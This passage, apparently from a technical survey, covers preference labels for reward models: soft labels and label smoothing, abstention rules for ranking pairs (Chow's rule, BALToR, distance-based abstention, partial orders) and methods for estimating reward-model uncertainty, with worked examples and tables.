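A trainer can also keep every pair and adjust the labels. Wang and colleagues tested several ways to do this, estimating each pair's margin as the average score difference across their ten models. *Label smoothing* counts each label as partly a win for the loser. An *adaptive margin* requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by the estimated margin before the loss becomes small. Their combined method replaces the label with a soft label, which is the choice probability implied by the estimated margin.

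These methods affect a close pair differently even when the estimate is perfect. Suppose labellers prefer one state 70% of the time and the ten models correctly estimate a margin of 0.85.

| Treatment | Fitted margin | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.85 | 70% |
| Soft labels from the estimate | 0.85 | 70% |
| 20% label smoothing | 0.49 | 62% |
| Adaptive margin | 1.69 | 84% |
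| Flipping labels that contradict the estimate | no finite value | 100% |

The adaptive margin doubles the true margin because the loss subtracts the estimate before fitting the labels. Flipping labels treats the 30% of labellers who prefer the other state as mistaken. This is appropriate when their labels are wrong, but it makes the labels unanimous even when the minority preference is real.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with each method and compared the results with ordinary training. GPT-4-turbo judged 100 test cases for each criterion. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining cases were ties.

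| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Flipping greatly improved harmlessness but made no clear difference to helpfulness or summaries. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels were concentrated among the harmful prompts, which would explain this pattern. Soft labels did well on harmlessness and summaries, but their lead on helpfulness could be due to chance. With ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on held-out data peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, even on labels that GPT-4 had checked. Accuracy stayed stable with flipping or soft labels.

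Soft labels therefore avoid two problems with filtering, since they keep close pairs in the comparison graph and don't turn a 70% preference into a unanimous one. But they depend on estimates from models trained on the original labels. If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong in the same way, all ten models will learn the error and the soft labels will repeat it.

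## When to abstain from ranking a pair

If a trainer keeps close pairs in the data, the resulting model predicts a choice probability for every pair, even when that probability is near one half. Users of the model then have to decide which predictions are strong enough to justify ranking a pair.

### Chow's rule for pairs

Suppose a wrong order has a loss of 1, a correct order has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the first state of a pair has choice probability p, ranking it first has an expected loss of 1 − p, and ranking the second state first has an expected loss of p. The lower expected loss is min(p, 1 − p), the probability of the less likely order. The system should therefore abstain when that probability is above c. This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that can reject a case.

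Under the Bradley-Terry model, the system abstains when the margin's absolute value is below ln[(1 − c)/c]. At c = 0.3, it abstains when the choice probability is between 30% and 70%, which corresponds to a margin between −0.85 and 0.85. At c = 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the more likely order is wrong at most half the time.

| Pair | Probability of the less likely order | Decision at c = 0.3 | Decision at c = 0.18 |
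|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.455 | Abstain | Abstain |
| B and C | 0.200 | B first | Abstain |
| A and C | 0.172 | A first | A first |

In these probabilities, an order counts as wrong if the next labeller disagrees with it. A trainer may care instead whether the order matches the majority of all labellers. If every choice probability was equally plausible beforehand, the 12–10 split leaves a 34% chance that the majority prefers B to A, and the 16–4 split leaves a 0.4% chance that the majority prefers C to B. At c = 0.3, the decisions don't change.

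The two definitions give different answers once there are more labels. If another 2,200 labels on A and B split 1,200 to 1,000, the chance that the majority prefers B falls below 0.01%. A system that aims to match the majority should then rank A first, but a system that aims to satisfy the next labeller should still abstain, because that labeller has a 45% chance of disagreeing. So label randomness is a reason to abstain only if each labeller's disagreement counts as an error.

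The rule is reliable only if the probabilities it receives are accurate. It would rank D above C based on only three labels, and with a light ridge penalty it would also rank E above C, although nobody has compared those two.

### Fixing the coverage instead of the cost

In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2025) argue that it is very hard to say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. They instead fix the *coverage*, the share of pairs that the system answers, and minimise the *selective risk*, its error rate on those pairs. For example, a company whose recruiters can review 20% of the comparisons between job candidates would set the coverage at 80%.

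"Abstaining Under Uncertain Pairwise Preference Labels in Reward Learning" proves that the best rule answers the pairs with the lowest *conditional risk* until it reaches the target coverage. A pair's conditional risk is the probability that the ranker's answer for it is wrong. If a rule answered a risky pair and refused an equally common but safer one, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing coverage. When several pairs are tied at the risk level where the rule reaches its target, it answers a random share of them.

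Suppose A–B, B–C and A–C come up equally often. Answering all three gives an error rate of 27.6%. At two-thirds coverage, the best rule abstains on A–B, and the error rate falls to 18.6%. At 90% coverage, the rule must answer a random 70% of A–B comparisons, and the error rate is 25.6%.

Chow's rule abstains on the same pairs as a fixed-coverage rule if c equals the threshold risk, but the two rules respond differently when the data change. A system with coverage fixed at 70% ranks 70% of pairs and abstains on the rest, whether labellers favour one state 95% of the time in every pair or split evenly on every pair.

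BALToR, the algorithm that Ferrara and colleagues propose, applies the theorem to a ranker that someone has already trained:

1. For each pair in a held-out set, compute the probabilities that the first item wins, that the second wins and that they tie. The pairs need no labels.
2. Estimate the risk as 1 minus the largest of the three probabilities.
3. Find the threshold that matches the target coverage. For 70%, it is the value that 70% of the estimated risks fall below.
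4. For a new pair, give the most likely answer if its risk is below the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

The probabilities come from the Rao-Kupper model or a similar model with normally distributed noise. Because "tie" is a valid answer, a pair with equal scores does not necessarily lead to an abstention. Ferrara and colleagues set the tie parameter so that two items with equal scores tie at the same rate as pairs in the whole dataset. If 72% of pairs are ties, the risk at a margin of 0 is 28%. The risk peaks at about 51% near a margin of 1.8, where a tie and a win are equally likely, so BALToR would abstain on those pairs first.

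They tested BALToR on three collections of search results, in which assessors had graded each document's relevance to a query. The ranker was LambdaMART, a standard method based on decision trees. The table gives the results with the Rao-Kupper model, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Dataset | Ties among answered pairs | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 | about 72% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
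| Web-30k | about 46% | 47.1% | 47.6% |
| OHSUMED | about 59% | 56.2% | 57.8% |

Actual coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, and the proportions of wins and ties among answered pairs stayed nearly constant. Accuracy improved only slightly. The gain on Web-30k implies that the ranker would have been right on about 46% of the refused pairs, compared with 47.6% of the answered ones, so the estimated risks barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On OHSUMED, accuracy varied by 6 to 7 points between splits, far more than the gain.

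Always answering "tie" would also have been right more often than BALToR on MQ2007 and OHSUMED, judging by the shares of ties. BALToR probably did poorly because LambdaMART is trained to order documents, which does not make the probabilities computed from its scores accurate. The theorem assumes that the risks are known, and in these experiments the optimal rule achieved little with poor estimates of them.

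Ferrara and colleagues also tried abstaining on the pairs with the highest entropy, which gave erratic results. With two answers, entropy and risk rank pairs identically, but with three they can rank them differently. A pair with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has an entropy of 1 bit and a risk of 50%, while a pair with 60%, 20% and 20% has an entropy of 1.37 bits and a risk of 40%. Abstaining by entropy would exclude the second pair first, although its top answer is more likely to be right.

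### Abstaining when two inputs are close

*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) bases abstention on the distance between two inputs instead of the probability of an error. The system abstains if the inputs are no more than γ apart. The loss is c for abstaining, 1 for a wrong order and 0 for a correct order.

This rule can abstain on pairs where labellers agree and rank pairs where they are split. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be very close as inputs, so the rule could abstain even if every labeller prefers the same one. If A and B were long responses with nothing in common, the rule would rank them despite the 12–10 split.

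Distance is used because of how rankers learn. Training can't easily minimise the number of wrongly ordered pairs, so it minimises a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Mao and colleagues ask whether a nearly minimal substitute loss guarantees nearly minimal errors. They study linear rankers and small neural networks with bounded weights, and substitutes that include the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin in favour of the correct order.

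For a linear ranker with weights bounded by W, γ alone determines which pairs the system refuses to rank. If the ranker's average hinge loss is within t of the best achievable, its abstention loss is provably within t/min(Wγ, 1) of the best achievable abstention loss. This bound omits correction terms that vanish when the best linear ranker is as good as any possible ranker. With W = 1 and t = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.01 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Abstaining adds the same amount to every ranker's loss because the refused pairs are the same, so the bound concerns only how well the ranker orders the remaining pairs.

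They prove that, without abstention, no useful guarantee of this kind exists for these rankers, or for any family whose scores can change only gradually with the input. If W = 1 and two inputs are 0.001 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.001. The exponential loss exp(−m), where m is the margin, then ranges only from 0.999 for the largest margin in the correct direction to 1.001 for the largest in the wrong direction. A ranker can therefore be within 0.002 of the minimum loss and still get the order wrong every time. The result holds even if labels never conflict, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about split labels. It is also a worst-case result, since the data can consist entirely of nearly identical inputs.

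Mao and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten numbered classes. They trained a network with the exponential loss to rank the images by class number, and measured the distance between two images as the largest difference between them in any input value. The table gives the average loss on 10,000 test pairs over three runs.

| Cost of abstaining | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
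|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.33% | 8.33% | 8.33% | 8.25% | 8.54% |
| 0.3 | 8.33% | 8.33% | 8.35% | 9.73% | 20.41% |
| 0.5 | 8.33% | 8.33% | 8.36% | 11.20% | 32.28% |

The system refused about 7% of pairs at γ = 0.7 and 59% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the network would have been wrong on about 11% of the refused pairs, compared with 8% of the others. Closeness was therefore a weak sign of error, and refusing these pairs helps only if the penalty for abstaining is less than about 0.11. The one improvement in the table, from 8.33% to 8.25%, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs without abstention (0.15 points).

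### From separate refusals to a partial order

Decisions made pair by pair may not form a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. A partial order can't contain cycles, and it must be *transitive*, meaning that if it ranks one state above a second and the second above a third, it must also rank the first above the third.

Applying Chow's rule directly to label frequencies can violate both requirements. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, where each majority is 70%, the rule at c = 0.35 ranks every pair and keeps the cycle, so best-of-N has no winner because each response loses to another. If the majorities are instead 75% for X over Y, 75% for Y over Z and 65% for X over Z, the rule at c = 0.3 ranks the first two pairs but abstains on the third, even though the first two rankings imply that X is above Z.

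Probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model avoid both problems. If the margins of X over Y and Y over Z both exceed the threshold, so does the margin of X over Z, which is their sum. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, prove the corresponding result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to complete rankings. Every probability threshold of one half or more gives a partial order.

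Ranking pairs by their fitted scores makes the rankings consistent with each other, but they may still misrepresent the labels. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, the fitted scores are equal, so the system abstains on all three pairs even though each has a clear majority.

Refusals need not be transitive, even in a valid partial order. At c = 0.18, the system refuses to rank A against B or B against C, but ranks A above C. If it treated refusals as ties, A would equal B and B would equal C, so A would equal C, and the system would discard a preference that 24 of 29 labels support. It should therefore treat a refusal as an unanswered comparison.

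Thresholding also can't produce every partial order. *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* (Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) characterises the ones it can produce. Suppose a system confidently ranks two of a language model's answers to a maths question and, separately, two of its poems. It should abstain from ranking any answer against any poem, because no labels connect the two prompts. But the margin of the better answer over the worse poem, plus the margin of the better poem over the worse answer, equals the sum of the two confident margins. Since both confident margins exceed the threshold, at least one of the cross-prompt margins must exceed it too. The system therefore needs a separate rule that forbids ranking across prompts.

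An earlier method, from Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues' *Predicting Partial Orders*, works with any ranker. It trains several rankers on random resamples of the data and treats the share that put one item above another as the support for that order. It keeps the orders whose support meets a threshold, set as low as possible without creating a cycle, and adds any orders that transitivity requires. If three rankers order the items X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, which forms a cycle. Removing it requires a threshold of unanimous support, which no order meets, so all three pairs stay unranked.

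The support mainly measures estimation uncertainty. If thousands of labels split in a 12 to 10 ratio in favour of A, nearly all resampled rankers would put A first, so this method would rank a pair that is left unranked under Chow's rule at c = 0.3. The orders it adds for transitivity may also have too little support of their own. Work on partial ranking from crowdsourced labels has since moved towards models that include ambiguous pairs from the start, as in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018).

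Abstention never increased the average error rate in tests on 16 two-class datasets, where the goal was to rank members of one class above members of the other. But its benefits varied greatly. Abstaining on 42% of pairs cut the error rate from 21% to 16% on the sonar data, but only from 34.1% to 33.5% on the breast data.

In a second set of tests, the error rate on the authorship data fell from 4.5% to 3.0% when the system abstained on 1.1% of pairs. Abstention could account for at most 1.1 points of that 1.5-point drop, so the rest probably came from combining ten rankers.

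### Calibration, costs and ties

Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, which match the observed frequencies of choices. Training only on pairs with unanimous labels can turn a 60% preference into a predicted 77%. At c = 0.3, the rule then ranks the pair even though 40% of labellers disagree with the order. Random label flips can make an 80% preference look like 68%, in which case the rule abstains on a pair it should rank.

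A fixed-coverage rule with two possible answers is less sensitive to these errors. Both distortions keep the pairs in the same order of risk, so the rule still abstains on the same ones. It can abstain on the wrong pairs if the distortion differs between pairs, for instance if labels on medical questions contain more mistakes than labels on poems. It will also miss its target coverage if new pairs are harder or easier than the held-out ones.

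The penalty for abstaining depends on what the system does afterwards. If it has to show one of the two responses anyway and picks at random, it will be wrong half the time. The penalty is then 0.5, and a system following Chow's rule never abstains.

Passing a refused pair to a person isn't always better than ranking it. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes people can resolve refused pairs correctly. Suppose the system asks one more randomly chosen labeller about A and B and adopts the answer. The next labeller would disagree with it 2 × (12/22) × (10/22) = 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.5% if the system ranked A first. For B and C, the figures are 32% and 20%. The extra answer helps estimate the choice probability, but on its own it is a worse guide than a known majority. Asking helps more if the person has relevant information, such as which response this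 user prefers.

The rule also assumes that every wrong order does the same harm. If two states are equally good, either order is harmless, so there is no reason to accept a penalty for abstaining. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues do not penalise a ranker for ordering two items that are truly tied, while Ferrara and colleagues count it as an error. On a dataset such as MQ2007, where most pairs are ties, that choice can determine whether abstention appears to help.

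Suppose instead that the loss from a wrong order equals the difference between the two scores. The margin of A over B is 0.18, with a standard error of 0.37. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the average loss from ranking A first is 0.07, about a twentieth of the gap between B and C. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the loss from it is smaller than that. This calculation assumes that the scores fairly measure how much a wrong order matters, which is false if most labellers overlooked a serious error in A.

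## What uncertainty estimates for reward models measure

In the running example, every state has its own score, so the label counts give the standard error of a margin, such as 0.37 for A over B. A reward model built on a language model computes all its scores from the same large set of parameters, so no simple count gives its standard errors. Researchers use several substitutes, which measure different things.

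Adding labels would help distinguish estimation uncertainty from label randomness. With 100 times as many labels on A and B, split in the same 12-to-10 ratio, estimation uncertainty about the margin should fall to a tenth of its previous value, while label randomness should stay the same.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Researchers use the average of the models' scores as a state's score and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls this the predominant method and lists Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system among its early examples. Many teams give each member a different random starting point. In 2022, Gleave and Irving also resampled the labels for each member. Others reduce computation by training only small output networks on top of one shared language model.

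An ensemble's spread depends on what varies between its members. The 22 direct comparisons of A and B give a margin of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.43. If each member estimates only this margin, the loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches 0.18 from any starting point and the spread is zero. Resampling the labels for each member raises the spread to about 0.43, and with 2,200 labels it would fall to 0.04. The spread from resampling therefore tracks estimation uncertainty. Members that differ only in their starting points can understate this uncertainty, although large networks have many minima and will disagree more than this example suggests.

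The arbitrary constant in each ensemble member's scores can also inflate the spread. Suppose one member scores A and B at 3.2 and 3.0, and another scores them at 8.2 and 8.0. Both predict the same preference, but the scores for A and for B each have a standard deviation of 3.5 across the two members. *RewardUQ* keeps each member's scores centred on zero by adding a penalty to the loss.

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal errors that all the members share. In the 70% preference cycle of X, Y and Z, for example, every Bradley-Terry member would converge on the same wrong prediction of 50%, so the spread would approach zero. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure in a small classification problem with one input. The ensemble had plenty of data but failed to fit the true probabilities where they varied rapidly, and its uncertainty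 estimate there was low. The experiment did not use reward models, but reward models that share a language model, a dataset and a loss have the same weakness.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the final step as uncertain. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, and the score is θ·z, where θ is a list of weights. Training starts from a normal prior over θ and finds the most probable weights given the labels. The *Laplace approximation* then places a normal distribution around those weights, which is narrower where the loss curves more sharply. The curvature is

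H = Σ p(1 − p)·(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, p is the predicted choice probability and λ is the strength of the prior. The uncertainty of a score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). It is large for a response whose features differ from those of earlier responses in a direction that no labelled pair has tested. More labels increase H, so this method estimates estimation uncertainty.

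*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. The uncertainty then depends on which pairs people labelled but not on how they answered. The table gives the resulting standard error of the margin for single pairs with a negligible prior.

| Record | With p(1 − p) | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 12–10 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 16–4 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 99–1 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

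Leaving out the factor makes every margin look at least twice as certain, and makes lopsided margins look far more certain than that. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant can correct their overall level but not the differences between pairs.

Scores can also be much more uncertain than the margin between them. If A, B and C each have their own weight, only the prior constrains the common level of their scores, because the labels depend only on differences. With λ = 0.1 and the factor included, each score has a standard deviation of 1.8, but the margin of A over C has a standard deviation of only 0.40. The overlap test in *RewardUQ* would classify A and C as an unconfident pair, although their margin is nearly four times its standard deviation. A system that only has to order pairs should use the uncertainty of the margin.

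### A variance for each response

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, let the reward model predict a variance directly. Their *probabilistic value head* is an output layer that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. It learns from the ratings in HelpSteer2 rather than from pairwise labels. For a rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

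log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

If raters give a certain kind of response a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time, the best fit is μ = 3 and s = 1. More ratings in the same proportions would not change s, so it measures label randomness. But s also includes any other variation that the mean fails to predict. It would still be 1 if raters always gave half of these responses a 2 and the other half a 4, and the network could not distinguish the two groups.

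Lou and colleagues intend the variance a reward model predicts to capture only label randomness. To measure estimation uncertainty, they train three of these models with different random seeds and take the largest gap between their rewards. They tested both measures on arithmetic problems, chosen as unfamiliar material because language models do poorly on them. The gap between models grew, as intended, but so did the variance predicted by a single model. A high variance may therefore mean that people disagree about a response or that the model has no basis for judging it. Both measures were still useful as warnings, since the models chose the better response more often when the researchers excluded uncertain cases.

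### Overlapping reward distributions

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also give each response a mean and a standard deviation, but learn both from ordinary pairwise labels. The probability that the first response wins is the average of σ(m), where m follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². They explain that the model learns the standard deviations this way because smaller ones make a label more probable when the model ranks the pair correctly, and larger ones make it more probable when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

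The labels constrain this spread only weakly. A 70% preference fits either a margin of 0.85 with no spread or a margin of about 1.7 with a standard deviation of 2 on each score. If the two means are equal, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the spread, so an even split gives no information about the spread. Margin and spread can be separated only through the way the network fits many pairs at once. The anchor labels of Fang and colleagues supply some of the missing information.

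Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation itself as the uncertainty. They measure how much two reward distributions overlap with the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate:

√[2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)] · exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))].

A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses, so it depends on where the response falls among them as well as on the evidence about it. For example, if three responses have means of −2, 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the middle one has an average overlap of 0.61 and the outer ones 0.37. The middle one looks more uncertain only because its mean lies between the other two.

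To simulate label randomness, the researchers reversed varying shares of the training labels. The average overlap rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. This is the right pattern, but it is weak evidence that the learned spread detects randomness, because reversals also pull the means together, which would raise the overlap even if every standard deviation stayed the same. To simulate a lack of knowledge, they scored responses about mathematics and law and responses in Chinese and Japanese. The overlap was 0.046 to 0.065, compared with 0.031 on familiar chat data. Both conflicting labels and unfamiliar material therefore raise the overlap, so a high value does not show which is present.

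### The comparison in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* tested four methods under the same conditions. Three are ensembles in a loose sense. Dropout switches off random parts of one network each time it computes a score. Adapters are small sets of trainable parameters added throughout a language model.

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Small output networks | 20 networks on fixed features | 32B |
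| Adapters | 8 separately trained adapters | 4B |
| Dropout | 20 random deletions before the last layer | 4B |
| Bayesian last layer | Laplace approximation | 32B |

The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000). They tested the models on RewardBench. Some models started from Qwen3, a general family of language models, and others from versions of Qwen3 already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million pairs.

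The main score rewards confident correct orders and penalises confident wrong ones. If W is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and T and F are the shares ordered confidently and correctly or confidently and wrongly, it is

T / [W + 0.2(1 − W)] − F / [(1 − W) + 0.2W].

A model that is right on 80% of pairs and confident about all of them scores 0.40. If it were confident about only 60% of pairs that it got right and 5% that it got wrong, it would score 0.58.

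The choice of starting model and its size affected the results most. The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but trailed the small output networks on UltraFeedback. Both methods rely on fixed features and did much better when the starting model was already a reward model. With a general starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust more of the language model. Gains diminished as models grew, partly because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct answers rose. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have obtained better estimates with a different starting model.

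To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions of similar size and compared each group's average prediction with how often the first response won. If a group's average prediction is 80% and the first response wins 72% of the time, the error is 0.08. The average error was typically below 0.10 for every method. They also checked whether observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds. The average violation was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small output networks on the 32B model. Small models made many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest.

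Estimates can achieve these results and still be of little use for abstention. Bounds of 0% and 100% are never violated, and a model that always predicted 50% would have no calibration error, because the test includes each pair in both orders. The main score guards against such uninformative answers, but neither measure shows whether a particular prediction of 50% is right.

### What one label per pair leaves open

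Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer the first response in each of 1,000 pairs it can't distinguish. In one case, labellers split evenly on every pair. In another, everyone prefers the first response in half the pairs and the second response in the other half. With one label per pair, both cases give about 500 labels for each side. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but its prediction is correct for each pair only in the first. In the second, it has yet to learn which response people prefer in each pair.

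Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that one observation cannot determine a probability. A learner therefore assumes that similar cases have similar probabilities, which lets it treat them as repeated tosses of roughly the same coin. Every estimate from pairs labelled only once depends on some assumption of this kind. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even when its stated uncertainty is low.

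### Why minimising a loss does not teach a model its ignorance

Bengs and colleagues explain why training a model to report its own estimation uncertainty fails, even though models learn to report probabilities. They separate three levels. The lowest is the label, such as "A". The next is the choice probability, such as 55%. The highest is a distribution of belief over possible choice probabilities, which is narrow when the learner has much evidence and wide when it has little.

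A model can learn the second level, the probability that labellers choose A over B, from labels because the logistic loss is lowest, on average, at the true probability. The third level, the model's uncertainty about that probability, has no true value to learn, because the probability is a fixed number and nobody can collect a sample of different values of it. The right width for this uncertainty depends on the model's evidence and prior assumptions, and is not a property of the labellers.

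Several methods nevertheless train the third level by averaging the loss over probabilities drawn from the learner's belief. The logistic loss is convex, so the average loss over a range of probabilities is always higher than the loss at their mean. The learner can therefore lower its loss by narrowing its belief to a single point. On the 12–10 record, a learner that starts with every probability equally plausible and updates correctly has an average total loss of 15.63, while one that is certain of 12/22 has a loss of 15.16. Complete certainty would give the lowest loss even if there were only two labels.

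The fix is to add a penalty for moving the belief away from a prior. With a suitable penalty, the belief that minimizes the loss is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the prior. After 12 wins in 22 comparisons, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points with a flat prior and 4.5 points with a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 wins on each side.

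The same algebra applies to two of the models that predict a variance. Lou and colleagues trained one version of their value head with a likelihood loss and another by drawing a rating from the predicted distribution and squaring its error. The average of the squared-error loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is always smallest at s = 0. The likelihood loss avoids this problem because the spread of ratings, unlike a learner's ignorance, has a true value. The squared-error version was more accurate on RewardBench (92.9% against 91.7%), but Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version to measure uncertainty because it modelled the distribution better.

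The theory of Sun and colleagues takes the logarithm of the averaged probability, which can favour a wide spread. But the sample code in the April 2025 version of their paper averages the logistic loss over the draws. This averaged loss always favours a smaller spread, even for pairs the model ranks wrongly. If their experiments used this code, the theory's explanation of why the spread grows does not apply to them.

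### Two labels per pair

Johnson and colleagues avoid the need for a prior by collecting two independent labels for each case. They train a model to predict both labels jointly, then compare how often it expects them to match with how often they would match by chance. The *covariance* is

P(both labels favour the first response) − P(one label does)².

They prove that if the joint predictions are calibrated, this covariance equals the variance of the true choice probabilities among pairs the model cannot distinguish. In the table, the model predicts 50% for a group of such pairs.

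| True choice probabilities | Both favour the first | Covariance | Typical error of the 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 points |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 41% | 0.16 | 40 points |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 50 points |

Another way to compute this is to let the model see the first label before it predicts the second. In the middle row, learning that the first labeller chose the first response raises the prediction from 50% to 41/50 = 82%, because the label shows which kind of pair this probably is. In the top row, the prediction doesn't change. The paper's title comes from Johnson and colleagues' comparison of this to a student copying an answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

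The second label has to come from a different, randomly chosen person. In the earlier example of a divided population, where half the people usually choose X and half usually choose Y, two random labellers agree no more often than chance. The covariance is zero, which is correct because the model already predicts the pooled probability of 50%. Two labels from one person would agree more often, and the method would wrongly count that person's stable taste as uncertainty in the model.

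More labels of the same kind may not reduce a positive covariance. If the network doesn't use the feature that separates the pairs, the covariance can persist with unlimited data, and only a better network or better inputs will reduce it. An ensemble would not detect this error, because its members would all converge to 50%.

The proof also requires calibrated joint predictions, which training does not guarantee. For binary labels, Johnson and colleagues show that a separate set of cases labelled twice can give valid confidence intervals even when the model is badly calibrated. Their method outperformed existing estimates in experiments on ambiguous images, synthetic language and navigation, but they did not test it on preferences between responses. Datasets such as MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, would allow such a test. For new data, labelling every pair twice halves the number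 of pairs a fixed budget can cover.

### Ensembles that represent people

An ensemble can also be designed so that its members permanently disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair, the weighted share of members that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For A and B, members with 54.5% of the weight would rank A first and the rest would rank B first. Each member is meant to represent one coherent point of view and can be used to train a separate policy.

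The disagreement in such an ensemble measures label randomness. With 2,200 labels split in the same ratio, the members should still divide 54.5 to 45.5, whereas an ensemble built to track estimation uncertainty would become nearly unanimous that A scores higher. A system that treated the 54.5 to 45.5 split as estimation uncertainty would keep requesting labels that could not remove it. Agreement can also mislead, since all the members might happen to rank an unfamiliar response the same way even though nobody has compared it and people's preferences are unknown.

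The theory assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference, so if some votes in a 12–10 split are mistakes, the ensemble represents them as a minority viewpoint. The ensemble also cannot recover the actual viewpoints, because many different mixtures of people produce the same share of votes on each pair.

A small ensemble can approximate the shares. Choosing k annotators at random and weighting their reward functions equally gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, that is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even when the exact shares are known for a single prompt. They instead build the ensemble one model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones and then adjusting all the weights.

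The experiment used ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, the last of which uses other reward models in place of annotators. Ensembles of just two to four models came closer to the labellers' shares than any single reward model that always votes for its higher-scoring response. Such a model is easy to beat on close pairs. For A and B, its squared error is at least (10/22)² = 0.21, while two ensemble members that disagree have an error of 0.002. But a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 54.5% has no error. The experiment therefore does not show that an ensemble predicts choice probabilities better than one ordinary model. The ensemble's advantage is that it provides separate reward functions to train on.

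Label noise also limits what such a test can detect. With four labels on an evenly split pair, the observed share varies so much that even a perfect ensemble has an average squared error of 0.0625. To find how uncertain the 54.5% is, a trainer could repeatedly resample the annotators and rebuild the whole ensemble. The variation between these ensembles would estimate that uncertainty, while disagreement within each one would still represent disagreement among people.

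## When abstaining on a single state is justified

A trainer who sees labellers split over a response may want to withhold its score altogether, and not only its order relative to one other response. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels on a state are split.
2. A state with split labels has an uncertain score.
3. An estimator can reveal this uncertainty.
4. A wrong score does more harm than no score.
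5. Therefore, the system should abstain on the state.

Each premise is true in some situations, but the argument gives the wrong result for A and B, the pair with the most even split in the running example.

### Do states have split labels?

Split labels are common, but each label describes a pair of states rather than a single state.

A won 12 of its 22 comparisons with B and 24 of its 29 with C, for a total of 36 out of 51, or 71%. This share depends on A's opponents as well as on A. If labellers compared A with B another 1,000 times and split in the same ratio, A's share would fall to 55%, although its fitted score would stay the same. A state that is compared only with close rivals will have split labels however good it is.

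The two ideas are easy to confuse in datasets such as HH-RLHF, where each response appears in only one comparison, so the labels on a response are also the labels on its only pair.

### Does a split make the score uncertain?

The fitted margins among A, B and C have these standard errors and 95% confidence intervals:

| Margin | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.18 | 0.37 | −0.55 to 0.91 |
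| A over C | 1.57 | 0.40 | 0.78 to 2.36 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 2.22 |

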